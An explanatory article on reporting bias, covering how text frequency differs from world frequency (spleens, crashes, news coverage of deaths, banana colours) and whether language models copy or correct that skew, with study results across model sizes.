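# How the gap between what text mentions and what is true shapes language model beliefs

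## Why is being mentioned different from being true?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of writing continues. It learns to do this from a corpus, an enormous collection of text that its developers gather mostly from the web, along with books, encyclopedias and academic papers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Most of the information in their answers therefore comes from what people wrote, which is not a representative sample of the world. People leave out what readers already know and dwell on what surprised them. They also repeat many falsehoods, sometimes because a whole community believes them and sometimes to deny them or tell a story. So the text frequency of a thing, meaning how often a corpus mentions it, can differ greatly from its world frequency, meaning how often it happens or is true in reality.

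### What the training objective rewards

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is a single exercise that the model goes through again and again. The model receives the opening of a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training program then looks up which token does come next and scores the prediction. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give the formula for the score, the cross-entropy loss:

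loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

Here w₁ to wₜ are the tokens so far, wₜ₊₁ is the token that follows in the corpus, p is the probability that the model gave to that token, and the sum runs over the T positions in the passage. The loss at a position is about 0.1 if the model gave the token that follows a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the average loss.

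During training, the correct answer is, in Jurafsky and Martin's words, "the next word in the corpus". The loss formula uses only the corpus's tokens and the model's probabilities, with no term for the state of the world. If a web page wrongly continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", the more probability the model gives to "Sydney", the lower its loss on that page.

A model can still pick up facts this way. Predicting the end of "The square root of 4 is" teaches it a little arithmetic, and predicting who wrote *A Room of One's Own* teaches it a little literary history. But Jurafsky and Martin also give a sentence that begins "The professor said that he", from which a model may learn to associate professors only with men, because the loss does not distinguish stereotypes from facts.

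A model reaches the lowest possible loss on a whole corpus when its probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes pretraining as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to data. Its main theorem is about errors that come from too little text, rather than from a skewed corpus. The proof assumes a corpus with no false statements and shows that a model fitted well to it should still make things up, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays. A skewed corpus can cause errors even when the text is plentiful and the model has learned it perfectly well.

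### The obvious and the striking

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) used the term reporting bias for the mismatch between reality and its description in text. The paper discusses programs that collect general knowledge by extracting statements from large bodies of text, often on the assumption that the more frequently people write something, the more likely it is to be true.

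One reason that the assumption fails is ordinary good manners in conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a maxim of quantity: say as much as the listener needs and no more. People mention a blue pencil and leave the yellow ones as pencils. Nobody who reports a suicide bombing adds that the bomber died. Some knowledge hardly ever reaches paper, because children acquire it before or alongside language: solid objects keep their shape, and you cannot grab what is out of reach. The stock example is breathing, which *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) still uses: "people murder" is a likelier pair of words in text than "people breathe". (Researchers have measured many such cases, some of them very lopsided.)

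The other reason is that people write about what interests them. A report on a forest fire counts the homes and people, but rarely the chipmunks. Gordon and Van Durme retell a story about Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge, which once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous because the only people it contained from that period were famous.

People mention what interests them, and interest depends on more than rarity, so we can't assume that whatever they mention is unusual. Brown hair is common, but people still mention it when describing a new acquaintance because they care about what people look like. Almost no one would record a scratch on someone's left biceps, even though it may be rarer than a pregnancy. What people mention also depends on genre, so a sports page and an encyclopedia distort the same week in different ways.

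A small formula keeps track of all this:

text count = world count × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the chance that an occurrence of something gets written about. Suppose there are 1,000 bananas, 900 yellow and 100 green, and writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones, because everyone expects yellow, and 20% of the green ones. The text then contains 900 × 0.01 = 9 mentions of yellow bananas and 100 × 0.20 = 20 mentions of green ones. Every mention is accurate, yet green bananas make up 10% of the bananas and 69% of the mentions (20 of 29).

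We can train a model to predict the colour word in those 29 mentions. If it gives green a probability of 0.69, its average loss is about 0.62, the lowest any model can reach on this text. If it gives green a probability of 0.10, the true proportion for bananas, its loss is about 1.62. Training would push a model that starts at 0.10 towards 0.69.

More text of the same kind would not help, because the ratio between the two reporting rates would stay the same. Ten thousand bananas give 90 yellow mentions and 200 green ones, and green's share is still 69%. Yellow bananas are nine times as common as green ones, so green mentions outnumber yellow ones when writers are more than nine times as likely to mention a green banana's color. Dividing each count by its reporting rate would recover the true numbers (90 ÷ 0.01 = 9,000 yellow and 200 ÷ 0.20 = 1,000 green), but corpora do not include those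 rates.

The banana example leaves out evidence that real text provides. A model learns separate probabilities for what follows each opening, so it can complete "Most ripe bananas are" differently from "She handed me a banana that was". Gordon and Van Durme point out that text also carries indirect evidence about what is normal, through presuppositions ("Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two) and disappointed expectations ("I dropped the glass, but it didn't break"). A reader who understood why people mention green bananas could work out that most bananas are some other colour. The arithmetic therefore shows what the loss rewards in one kind of sentence, but not what a model trained on other text as well will conclude.

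### Asserting a sentence and mentioning it

The formula works for things that happen but fails for false claims. The Sun goes round the Earth zero times a year, and zero multiplied by any reporting rate is zero, yet the claim appears regularly in text. Gordon and Van Durme ran KNEXT, a program that turns parsed sentences into general claims, over a collection that included news, books, weblogs and Wikipedia. It extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. They suggest that such mistakes can arise when the program misreads a denial or correctly reads a text that is inaccurate or fantastical.

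Philosophers have long distinguished between using a word and mentioning it. The writer of "Jim went to Paris" uses the word "Jim" to talk about a man, while the writer of "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), which warns that nobody has found an uncontroversial way to draw the line exactly. Reporters often use and mention words at the same time, as when one writes that a court found that a law "makes no sense".

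The distinction applies to whole claims as well as words. A writer asserts a claim only when vouching for it, but can also write it down to quote, question, deny or imagine it. Geach (1965) argued in *Assertion* that "a proposition may occur in discourse now asserted, now unasserted" without any change in content. He also argued that ordinary language has almost no expressions that reliably mark an assertion. Even "it is true that" doesn't, because a writer can put "if" in front of it. At best, readers of nonfiction can presume that the author asserts a sentence that stands alone between full stops, though various things can overturn that presumption.

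A plain count of words in text doesn't distinguish assertions from other uses. Denials are especially hard to separate because it is hard to deny a claim without repeating it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used existing datasets to collect 1,826 pairs of statements containing hate speech or misinformation and replies rebutting them. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while the replies to misinformation came partly from real social media posts and partly from recruited participants. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. In one pair, a post calls a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy", and the reply repeats that claim in full while calling it inaccurate. When the researchers asked GPT-4, among the strongest models at the time, to classify such texts, it mistook 23%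 of the rebuttals of misinformation for misinformation. That figure is out of date as a measure of what models can do, but it gives some idea of how similar the two kinds of text look.

A fictional statement can be false without the text denying it, and usually nothing in the sentence labels it as fiction. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan has a model continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was", "Twinkle twinkle", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, went after the ring was destroyed. The first answer, Neil Armstrong, is a fact about the physical world. Frodo's return to the Shire is a fact about an invented world, and "little star" is at most a fact about a rhyme. The model's task is the same in all three cases, which is to predict the next token.

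A good predictor has to track the context of a claim, because a passage that opens with "It is a myth that" continues differently from one that endorses the claim, and novels continue differently from news. But the loss does not require a model that recognizes a denial to also conclude that the claim is false.

Errors that a whole community shares are worse still, because they have no frame around them. In a corpus of medieval astronomy, writers would sincerely state, without qualification, that the Sun circles the Earth, and Geach's presumption would be wrong every time. Kalai and colleagues describe this problem as "garbage in, garbage out", since large corpora contain many factual errors that pretrained models may replicate. They add that later training on chosen examples and people's preferences between answers reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy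 theories. Presumably it reduces only the errors that the people supplying the examples and preferences don't share.

### What it means for a model to believe something

Completing a sentence about a banana with "green" is not enough to show that a model believes most bananas are green. Here, "model belief" is a working label for a claim that a model asserts, uses in reasoning and maintains when challenged. A model that believed most bananas are green would say so when asked directly, assume it when planning a fruit display, and stick to it when a user objected. Researchers have tests for how deep a belief goes in this sense. The label applies whether or not the claim is true, and whether or not the model has any subjective experience of holding it.

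Researchers disagree about whether "belief" is the right word. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model has no beliefs, because it only predicts sequences and cannot check its words against anything outside the text. In his view, it stores knowledge roughly as an encyclopedia does. He has since explained, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), that he was giving advice about how to use the word, not making a claim about what models are. He thinks the word fits better as systems gain senses and the ability to act, so that one could, for example, check whether a pot is full of water and report back. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that if models have any implicit beliefs, those beliefs are about which tokens tend to go together.

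Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the sceptics infer how a system works from what its training aimed at. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans track the truth in some matters all the same, because doing so helped. A model might likewise track truth because that helps to predict text. Whether it does is an empirical question, and they propose four conditions for calling something inside a model belief-like:

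- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it is consistent across logically related sentences and across rephrasings.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for cities as for numbers or people.
- Use: the model draws on it in producing its output.

All four are matters of degree. The reply seems right, but it shows only that a text predictor could track truth. Tracking the truth made the prediction worse in the banana sentences, so the argument is strongest where the text matches what is true.

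More recent evidence supports using the word "belief", at least for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a range of models on 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 differently worded questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. From a model's answers to some of the questions, they inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's answers to the rest. The predictions ranked answers correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. The test covers only yes-or-no unknowns, and it measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so a model that consistently took most bananas to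 be green, and bet accordingly, could pass it.

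## How far does text depart from the world?

Measuring reporting bias requires knowing how often people write about something and how often it happens. Researchers can count the first in a large corpus. The second is harder to get, because nobody records every breath or hug. Gordon and Van Durme therefore chose things whose true frequency is either obvious, such as how many people have a spleen, or on record, such as how many planes crashed in a given year.

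### Spleens, murders and late arrivals

They took their text frequencies from *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1* (Brants and Franz, 2006), a Google dataset that lists English phrases of up to five words and how often each occurs in about a trillion words of web text. Their other measure was KNEXT, the program that had 126 times extracted the claim that the Sun circles the Earth. In an example from Rudinger's *Bias in Text* (2017), KNEXT turns "The man put his hands in his pockets" into "A person may have hands". By 2013 it had produced 73 million different claims.

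| Phrase | Web mentions | Times KNEXT produced the matching claim |
|---|---|---|
| (his, her, my, your) head | 18,907,427 | 1,004,300 |
| … eye(s) | 18,455,030 | 934,721 |
| … liver | 246,937 | 9,452 |
| … spleen | 47,216 | 1,568 |
| … gallbladder | 17,419 | 991 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

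Heads are mentioned in text more than 1,000 times as often as gallbladders. If we used these counts to estimate how common each body part is, and assumed that everyone has eyes, we would conclude that about one person in 400 has a spleen. Murder is mentioned almost four times as often as breathing, which everyone does thousands of times a day.

The counts are crude. "Was late" also matches "it was late when we got home", which is about the hour. But KNEXT's claims are specifically about people, and there the gap is even wider, at 31,168 to 14. The two measures disagree about murder. KNEXT counts breathing more often than murder because it discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim. KNEXT also extracted the claims that pigs may fly, from the idiom, and that lies may be true, from the title of the film *True Lies*. The table is good evidence of large distortions, but the exact ratios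 depend on the counting method.

An earlier evaluation of KNEXT gives less support to the idea that repetition is a sign of truth. People rated 480 of its claims, and those it had extracted at least twice were rated higher than those it had extracted only once. Beyond two extractions, the ratings stayed roughly the same. A second extraction presumably rules out some parsing errors.

### Counting crashes

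Gordon and Van Durme compared official counts of road and air crashes in the United States in 2006 with the number of times phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" occur in the web data. The last column shows mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Web mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
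| Plane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The last column takes the place of the reporting rate in the formula "text count = world count × reporting rate". Its values can exceed 1, so they are average numbers of mentions rather than probabilities, but they distort the counts in the same way. A plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

A reader who estimated risk only by counting mentions of crashes in web data would think that nearly a quarter of all crashes are plane crashes, because planes account for 23% of the mentions. The true share is about 0.002%. Adjusting for distance traveled makes the estimate worse. The web data contain about 1 mention of a car crash per million miles driven, 22 of a motorcycle crash per million miles ridden, and 91 of a plane crash per million miles flown. The reader would conclude that a mile by plane is 88 times as likely to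 end in a crash as a mile by car, when it is about 206 times less likely. The reader would be right that motorcycles are more dangerous than cars, but would put the ratio at 21 when it is about 3.

The 7,300 is only a rough guide, for two reasons. First, the web pages describe crashes from every country and decade, and some from films, while the official figures cover one country in one year. Better-matched figures would lower all three rates, perhaps the plane rate most, but to remove the skew they would have to lower the plane rate 18,000 times more than the car rate. Second, a plane crash can involve far more people than a car crash, so some extra attention is reasonable. But even if we count every plane crash 200 times, once for each of 200 passengers, the plane rate is still about 90 times the car rate.

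### Why writers mention some things and skip others

Grice's maxim of quantity accounts for much of the gap between what text mentions and what is true. He thought cooperative speakers give as much information as is needed and no more. Rudinger illustrates the two ways of breaking this maxim with answers to the question "What are you doing?" "Breathing, and occasionally blinking" is true but gives too little information. "Reading a paper for class, printed on recycled paper but poorly stapled" gives too much. People therefore mostly write about breathing when something has affected it, and about punctuality when someone had doubted it.

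*Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world* tested this directly. The researchers collected nearly 5,000 adjective-noun pairs from everyday conversation and had people rate how typical the adjective was of the noun, so "orange carrot" would rate higher than "purple carrot". Adults talking to each other, parents talking to children, and children all used adjectives mostly for atypical features. Parents of very young children also commented on typical ones, which fits Grice's account, since a toddler may not yet know that carrots are orange.

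People also write more often about events they find interesting. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, but "won the race" occurs 66,011 times in the web data and "lost the race" 10,430 times. Neutral wordings such as "entered the race" and "took part in the race", which carry no stigma, occur only 22,512 times in total. "Won the Academy Award" is more than three times as common as "nominated for the Academy Award", although there are more nominees than winners.

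Interest and surprise have opposite effects on how often text mentions brown and red hair. "Brown hair" has 594,997 mentions and "red hair" has 382,989. Interest keeps brown hair ahead, and it is also more common in reality, but red hair is far rarer than these counts suggest. With fruit, surprise has the stronger effect, and "green banana" is a more likely phrase than "yellow banana", according to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*.

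Low counts of mentions in text are hard to interpret because people tend to leave out trivial things. They seldom write about spleens because everyone has one, or about minor scratches because nobody cares. A thing can therefore be nearly absent from text either because it is almost universal or because it is rare and dull.

All of these rates vary by genre. *Misrepresentation of Overall and By-Gender Mortality Causes in Film* (2025) compared deaths in a fan-made database of film scenes with real mortality. In films, deaths from causes outside the ten leading real ones outnumber deaths from heart disease, the real leading cause, by a factor of more than 800. A cardiology journal would instead overrepresent heart disease. How often a corpus mentions each cause of death therefore depends on how much of each genre its makers include.

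### What people die of and what the news covers

The skew is easy to measure in news coverage of deaths, because governments count deaths carefully and news archives are searchable. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths in the United States in 2023 with that year's coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. The 15 causes it covered accounted for 76% of all deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times.

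The team's method of counting articles inflates the ratios for terrorism and homicide. In a methods note with the same title, Acisu (2025) explains that the team counted an article if it used the relevant keywords several times, whether or not it reported a death. The terrorism count therefore included articles about terrorism abroad, in a year that included the Hamas attack on Israel, while the deaths were the 16 that occurred in the United States. The homicide keywords included "assault" and "shooting", which people often survive. These choices could not explain why heart disease, with 29% of the deaths, got about 3% of the New York Times's coverage.

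A longer series points the same way. Isch's *Death in the news* compared deaths from 14 causes with articles about them from several large American publishers between 1999 and 2020. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. In the crash table's units, those are 0.003, 0.3 and 36 articles per death. The period includes September 2001, so the high figure for terrorism doesn't depend on choosing a year with few terrorism deaths. Coverage of a given cause rises and falls slightly with deaths from it, but changes in deaths account for only about 2% of the changes in coverage, so a reader could not rely on the news even for the direction of a trend.

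The three outlets in the 2023 comparison differ in their politics but hardly at all in which deaths they cover. When Acisu repeated the count with more than 200 American news sources, cancer and COVID-19 did somewhat better and terrorism slightly worse, but the overall results barely changed. Adding more sources to a corpus cancels out errors that differ from source to source, but these outlets share the same skew, presumably because they compete for readers with the same tastes.

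A 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and others asked people to estimate the yearly deaths from 41 causes, and reported that their estimates were distorted in roughly the same way as news coverage. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed its data together with two later replications, from Germany and Switzerland. The media clearly over-represented dramatic causes of death in all three, but people's estimates showed a reliable bias towards those causes only in the original study, and the pooled data favoured there being no bias. Pachur's further analyses suggest that people draw on deaths among those they know, and give less weight to deaths they have only read about. The imaginary reader who counts mentions is therefore a poor model of a person, who has evidence from outside the text, but a program that learns only from text has to find any such independent evidence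 within the text.

### Recovering what writers leave out

Text does convey some of what people rarely state outright, through the presuppositions ("Both my legs hurt") and disappointed expectations ("it didn't break") that Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for. Presuppositions can reveal customs as well as anatomy. For example, "I forgot the money to buy groceries" presupposes that people pay for groceries with money. "I hadn't slept in days" even indicates roughly how often people sleep, since it would be an odd complaint if people normally slept once a week.

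Plain statements about unusual things also carry information about what is usual. "The tree had no branches" suggests that trees usually have them. But the inference is sometimes weak. From "Molly handed me a blue pencil", a reader can infer only that pencils are probably not always blue, not that they are usually yellow.

These constructions work one sentence at a time, and they show what is normal better than they show proportions. They can also be skewed. Phrases that identify a particular thing, such as "the man I met yesterday", tend to mention more ordinary facts than direct assertions do, but people still write "plane that crashed" far more often than "plane that landed".

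A more systematic approach is to model what writers omit. *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that separates facts from mentions of facts. It assumes that writers leave out what readers can work out for themselves. For example, a reporter who names the winner of an American football game need not name the loser. It also assumes that writers add a fact when leaving it out would mislead. One news story described a man as "an Egyptian-born Canadian" because readers would otherwise have taken him for an Egyptian citizen.

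The program starts with candidate rules, such as "if one team lost, the other won", and gives each a weight. It uses the current rules to guess the facts each article left out, adjusts the weights to fit the articles with those guesses filled in, and repeats. The researchers compared the program with a standard method that assumes facts go missing at random.

In 55 reports of games from the 2010 season, 98% mentioned either the winner or the loser, but not both. If writers had omitted facts at random, the figure would have been about 48%. The program reconstructed every game that a system with the correct rules could have reconstructed, while the standard method reconstructed half of them.

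A ship's owner and its flag can belong to different countries. Of the paper's 41 stories about ships hijacked off Somalia, 16 mentioned both countries, and the two differed in 14 of those. Someone who learned only from those 16 stories would conclude that the countries differ 88% of the time. If the other 25 stories mentioned one country because the two were the same, the figure is 14 out of 41, or 34%. Sorower and colleagues' program gave a probability of 1.000 that the missing country was the same as the one mentioned. Most of that certainty comes from the assumption that writers leave out the second country when it matches the first. The paper describes no check against a shipping register, and some journalists may not have known the second country.

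The method also performs worse as more information is omitted. In a simulation where no training article contained a complete record, the program fully reconstructed 41% of games with equally sparse records, but it also learned the rule that the home team always wins.

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) showed what would follow if writers strictly left out what readers can infer. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too, so a writer who never wastes words would hardly ever put the second after the first. One could then detect entailment from how rarely certain sentences follow each other, using only the probabilities of an ideal language model. The paper noted that real speakers depart from this assumption by repeating themselves in case the listener missed something.

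That weakness turned out to be serious. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models. On general collections of sentence pairs, entailed sentences were more likely to follow, the opposite of what the test predicts, although the predicted direction held for some constructions, including "and" and "or". They also found that human writing is more redundant than the test assumes. Between 0.24% of sentences (in Wikipedia) and 1.88% (in a collection of news articles) already followed from the five sentences before them, whereas a strict Gricean writer would produce fewer than 0.005%. People restate things partly to explain them. Football reporters may come close to Grice's ideal when naming winners and losers, but if we correct for omissions as though every writer did so, we will infer too much from what writers leave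 out.

### One count and two unknowns

Instead of modelling writers, we could try to divide out the reporting rates. In the web data, "was late" outnumbers "was on time" by about 15 to 1. If all these mentions were about people arriving at appointments, and writers were k times as likely to mention a late arrival as a punctual one, the share of arrivals that were late would be 15 ÷ (15 + k).

| k | Share of arrivals that were late |
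|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 135 | 10% |
| 1,485 | 1% |

Every row fits the text perfectly, so the problem is underdetermined, meaning that the data provide no basis for choosing among the many possible solutions. We can rule out the first row by common sense, but that relies on knowledge about the world that we didn't get from the text.

Adding a second corpus whose writers have different habits does not reveal the true share. Suppose mentions of late arrivals outnumber mentions of punctual ones by 15 to 1 on the web and by 3 to 1 in private diaries. These two ratios depend on three unknowns, the true share and a value of k for each kind of writer. Each new source adds one equation and one unknown, so we always have one equation too few. We can work out that web writers favour lateness five times as strongly as diarists do, but not how strongly either does.

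Counting mentions can't show what share of events gets reported, so that figure has to come from another source. *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors* identified suicides in India through a community survey, conducted detailed interviews about 155 of them, and asked whether the press had covered each death. Newspapers had reported 61 of the 155, or 39%. The rate was 29% in Tamil Nadu and 47% in Uttar Pradesh. If newspapers in each state reported 100 suicides, the best estimates of the true numbers would be about 347 and 212, so equal coverage would conceal a large difference. These estimates are rough, since the margin of error for Tamil Nadu's rate runs from 18% to 43%, which puts the true number there anywhere between about 235 and 550.

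Sometimes a corpus contains the real-world count. Gordon and Van Durme took their crash figures from a US Department of Transportation report published online, so a corpus that includes the report includes the right answer about planes and cars. A program that only counts phrases would miss that answer, because it would just add the report's few mentions of crashes to the millions of others.

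## Do models copy the skew or correct it?

A program that only counts phrases will copy the skew in its corpus, but a language model could do better by combining evidence from many contexts. Researchers test whether models do this by asking about checkable facts, such as the usual colour of a carrot, and seeing whether the answers are closer to the truth or to the phrase counts. In tests from 2020 and 2021, small models did about as badly as the counts. By 2022, much larger models were far more accurate about typical colours than the counts were. Later work on events, pictures and population statistics has had more mixed results.

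### Early models and rare events

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison using BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019. They chose actions ranging from the constant (breathing, blinking) to the very rare (being murdered) and used US statistics to estimate how often each happens in a person's lifetime. They then measured how strongly each model favoured each verb as an ending for openings such as "The person is", and compared these scores with phrase counts from the Google web data that Gordon and Van Durme used.

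The models gave every action some score, even those with a phrase count of zero. Their scores were closer to the truth than the counts were for blinking and eating, but not for thinking or breathing. They also overrated some rare events, such as dying, even more than the counts did. Shwartz and Choi measured the overall error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. It was 2.94 for the phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so all three models were less accurate than the counts on this measure.

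The errors seem to reflect each model's training data. BERT's training data included Wikipedia, which has many entries on dead people, and BERT's most likely completion of "The person is" was "killed". RoBERTa was trained on web text and overestimated the likelihood of newsworthy events such as murder and arrest.

These results are dated, and the prompts were always a harsh test of knowledge. Completing "The person is" doesn't require a model to estimate how often people do anything, so a model that ranks "killed" above "breathing" may just be predicting text well, as it was trained to do. Shwartz and Choi acknowledged that such scores are not frequencies, but used them because other researchers often treated them as a sign of what a model rates as plausible.

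They also tried the remedy of looking for disappointed expectations, but the models they tested could not use this indirect evidence. They used multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, such as whether a girl who found a bug in her cereal then lost her appetite or poured milk into the bowl. Alongside plain statements of each option, they had the models score sentences like "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite". Accuracy fell for four of the five models. One model rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water. It had learned the link between onions and watering eyes but was not sensitive to the "not".

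### The colour of a banana

Colour allows a cleaner test because people can say what colour things usually are. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (*The World of an Octopus*, 2021) built a dataset called CoDa by asking online workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. The researchers included spinach in every batch as a check and rejected the work of anyone who rated it less than half green. They sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour (such as carrots), 208 with two to four (such as apples) and 115 that come in any colour (such as shirts).

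They also found that, in Google's collection of digitised books, a colour word came directly before 5.6% of mentions of one-colour objects, compared with 9.7% for objects with a few colours and 20.3% for objects that come in any colour. Writers mention colour least when readers can guess it. For example, "green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

Guessing that an object's usual colour is the one that most often precedes its name in those books gives the right answer for 43.9% of the one-colour objects. The best RoBERTa model got 42.9%, the best GPT-2 model 40.4% and the best ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) 34.3%, even though the researchers tried several wordings for each object and kept the best result. The models' colour rankings also resembled the text more than they resembled people's ratings.

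Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the test to shape, material and size. They found that larger models did no better and concluded that the data was the key factor. Their comparison of sources supports that conclusion. Labels that people had attached to photographs gave the right colour for 80% of one-colour objects, while sentences from Wikipedia gave it for only 36%. Wikipedia's most common colour for penguins was blue, because there is a species called the blue penguin. People describing a picture for a dataset evidently mention obvious things that encyclopedia writers skip.

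The first half of that claim was contradicted within the year. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran CoDa on far larger models, up to Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2. The prompt was "It is known that most bananas have the color", with the object changed each time. The table shows results for prompts that also contained five solved examples. OpenAI did not publish the GPT-3 sizes, so those listed are outside estimates.

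| Source of answers | Correct, all objects | Correct, one-colour objects | Correlation with people | Correlation with phrase counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | 36.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 20.5% | 19.7% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 32.3% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 53.5% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 63.1% | 82.3% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
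| PaLM, 8 billion | 43.8% | 53.0% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 58.2% | 73.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 64.9% | 80.8% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

To calculate the correlations, the researchers ranked the 11 colours for each object by the model's probabilities, by people's ratings and by the phrase counts, then measured how similar the orders were. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The smaller models' rankings were closer to the counts than to people's ratings. As the models grew, their agreement with people kept rising while their agreement with the counts levelled off, so the largest models were closer to people.

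The crossover comes almost entirely from better agreement with people, since the correlation with the counts fell by only one or two hundredths. That correlation should fall further if the models keep improving. A model that ranked colours exactly as people do would have a correlation of 0.44 with the counts, because that is the correlation between the counts and people's rankings. The largest models still seem to reflect some of the skew, since their correlations with the counts are 0.56 and 0.60.

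Without the five examples, even the largest models stayed closer to the counts than to people. GPT-3's correlation was 0.43 with people and 0.65 with the counts, and PaLM's figures were 0.46 and 0.66. Accuracy on one-colour objects fell from 82% to 71% for GPT-3 and from 81% to 53% for PaLM. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of hundreds of other things, so presumably the model already had the information and the examples made it clearer what kind of answer the question called for.

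Liu and colleagues raise several doubts about their result. The phrase counts came from Google Books, not the models' training data, though they think this mismatch is unlikely to explain scores above 80%. More seriously, the counts cover only phrases of two or three words, with the colour directly before the object. A longer passage might well explain that bananas turn yellow as they ripen, and a large model could have memorised it. The models may also have learned how writers use "most", since people often write "green banana" but have little reason to write that most bananas are green.

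Either explanation would help account for the result, which would still be useful. Like a careful reader, the models would be relying on sentences in which writers describe what is typical, instead of giving every mention of a banana equal weight. This works only when such sentences exist and the question resembles them.

Newer small models still show the effect of skewed counts. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), which studies how models put their own internal representations into words, measured colour bias in four Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the imbalance in training frequency was one standard deviation larger, the odds of a biased answer were 5.7 to 9.3 times as high. But the imbalance predicted individual cases poorly. Ranking cases by imbalance placed a biased case above an unbiased one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

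### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Somebody has probably written down an object's typical colour. It is harder to find a sentence stating that nannies tutor boys more often than boys tutor nannies. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) gave models pairs of sentences in which one was more plausible than the other, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. In some pairs the less plausible sentence described something impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"), and in others it described something unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny").

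On average, five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, scored the possible event higher than the impossible one in 96% of pairs, but the likely event higher than the unlikely one in only 78%. People's ratings did so in 100% and 95% of pairs. Larger models did better at separating likely from unlikely events, but even MPT reached only 84%.

The two kinds of pair also differ in other ways. A laptop is not alive, and the sentences about people used slightly rarer words. So the researchers tried pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which kept a living person as the subject and used more common words. The models averaged 89% and people 99%. The models' score lies between their two earlier results, so neither difference fully explains the gap.

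Reporting bias could explain some of the rest. People like to write about unlikely events that happen, but they hardly ever write about impossible ones outside fiction and jokes. Suppose nannies tutor boys 100 times as often as boys tutor nannies, but writers are 50 times as likely to mention a case of a boy tutoring a nanny. Nannies tutoring boys would then appear in text only twice as often as the reverse. A model that copied these frequencies would have only a slight preference for the likelier event, and a small difference in wording could reverse it.

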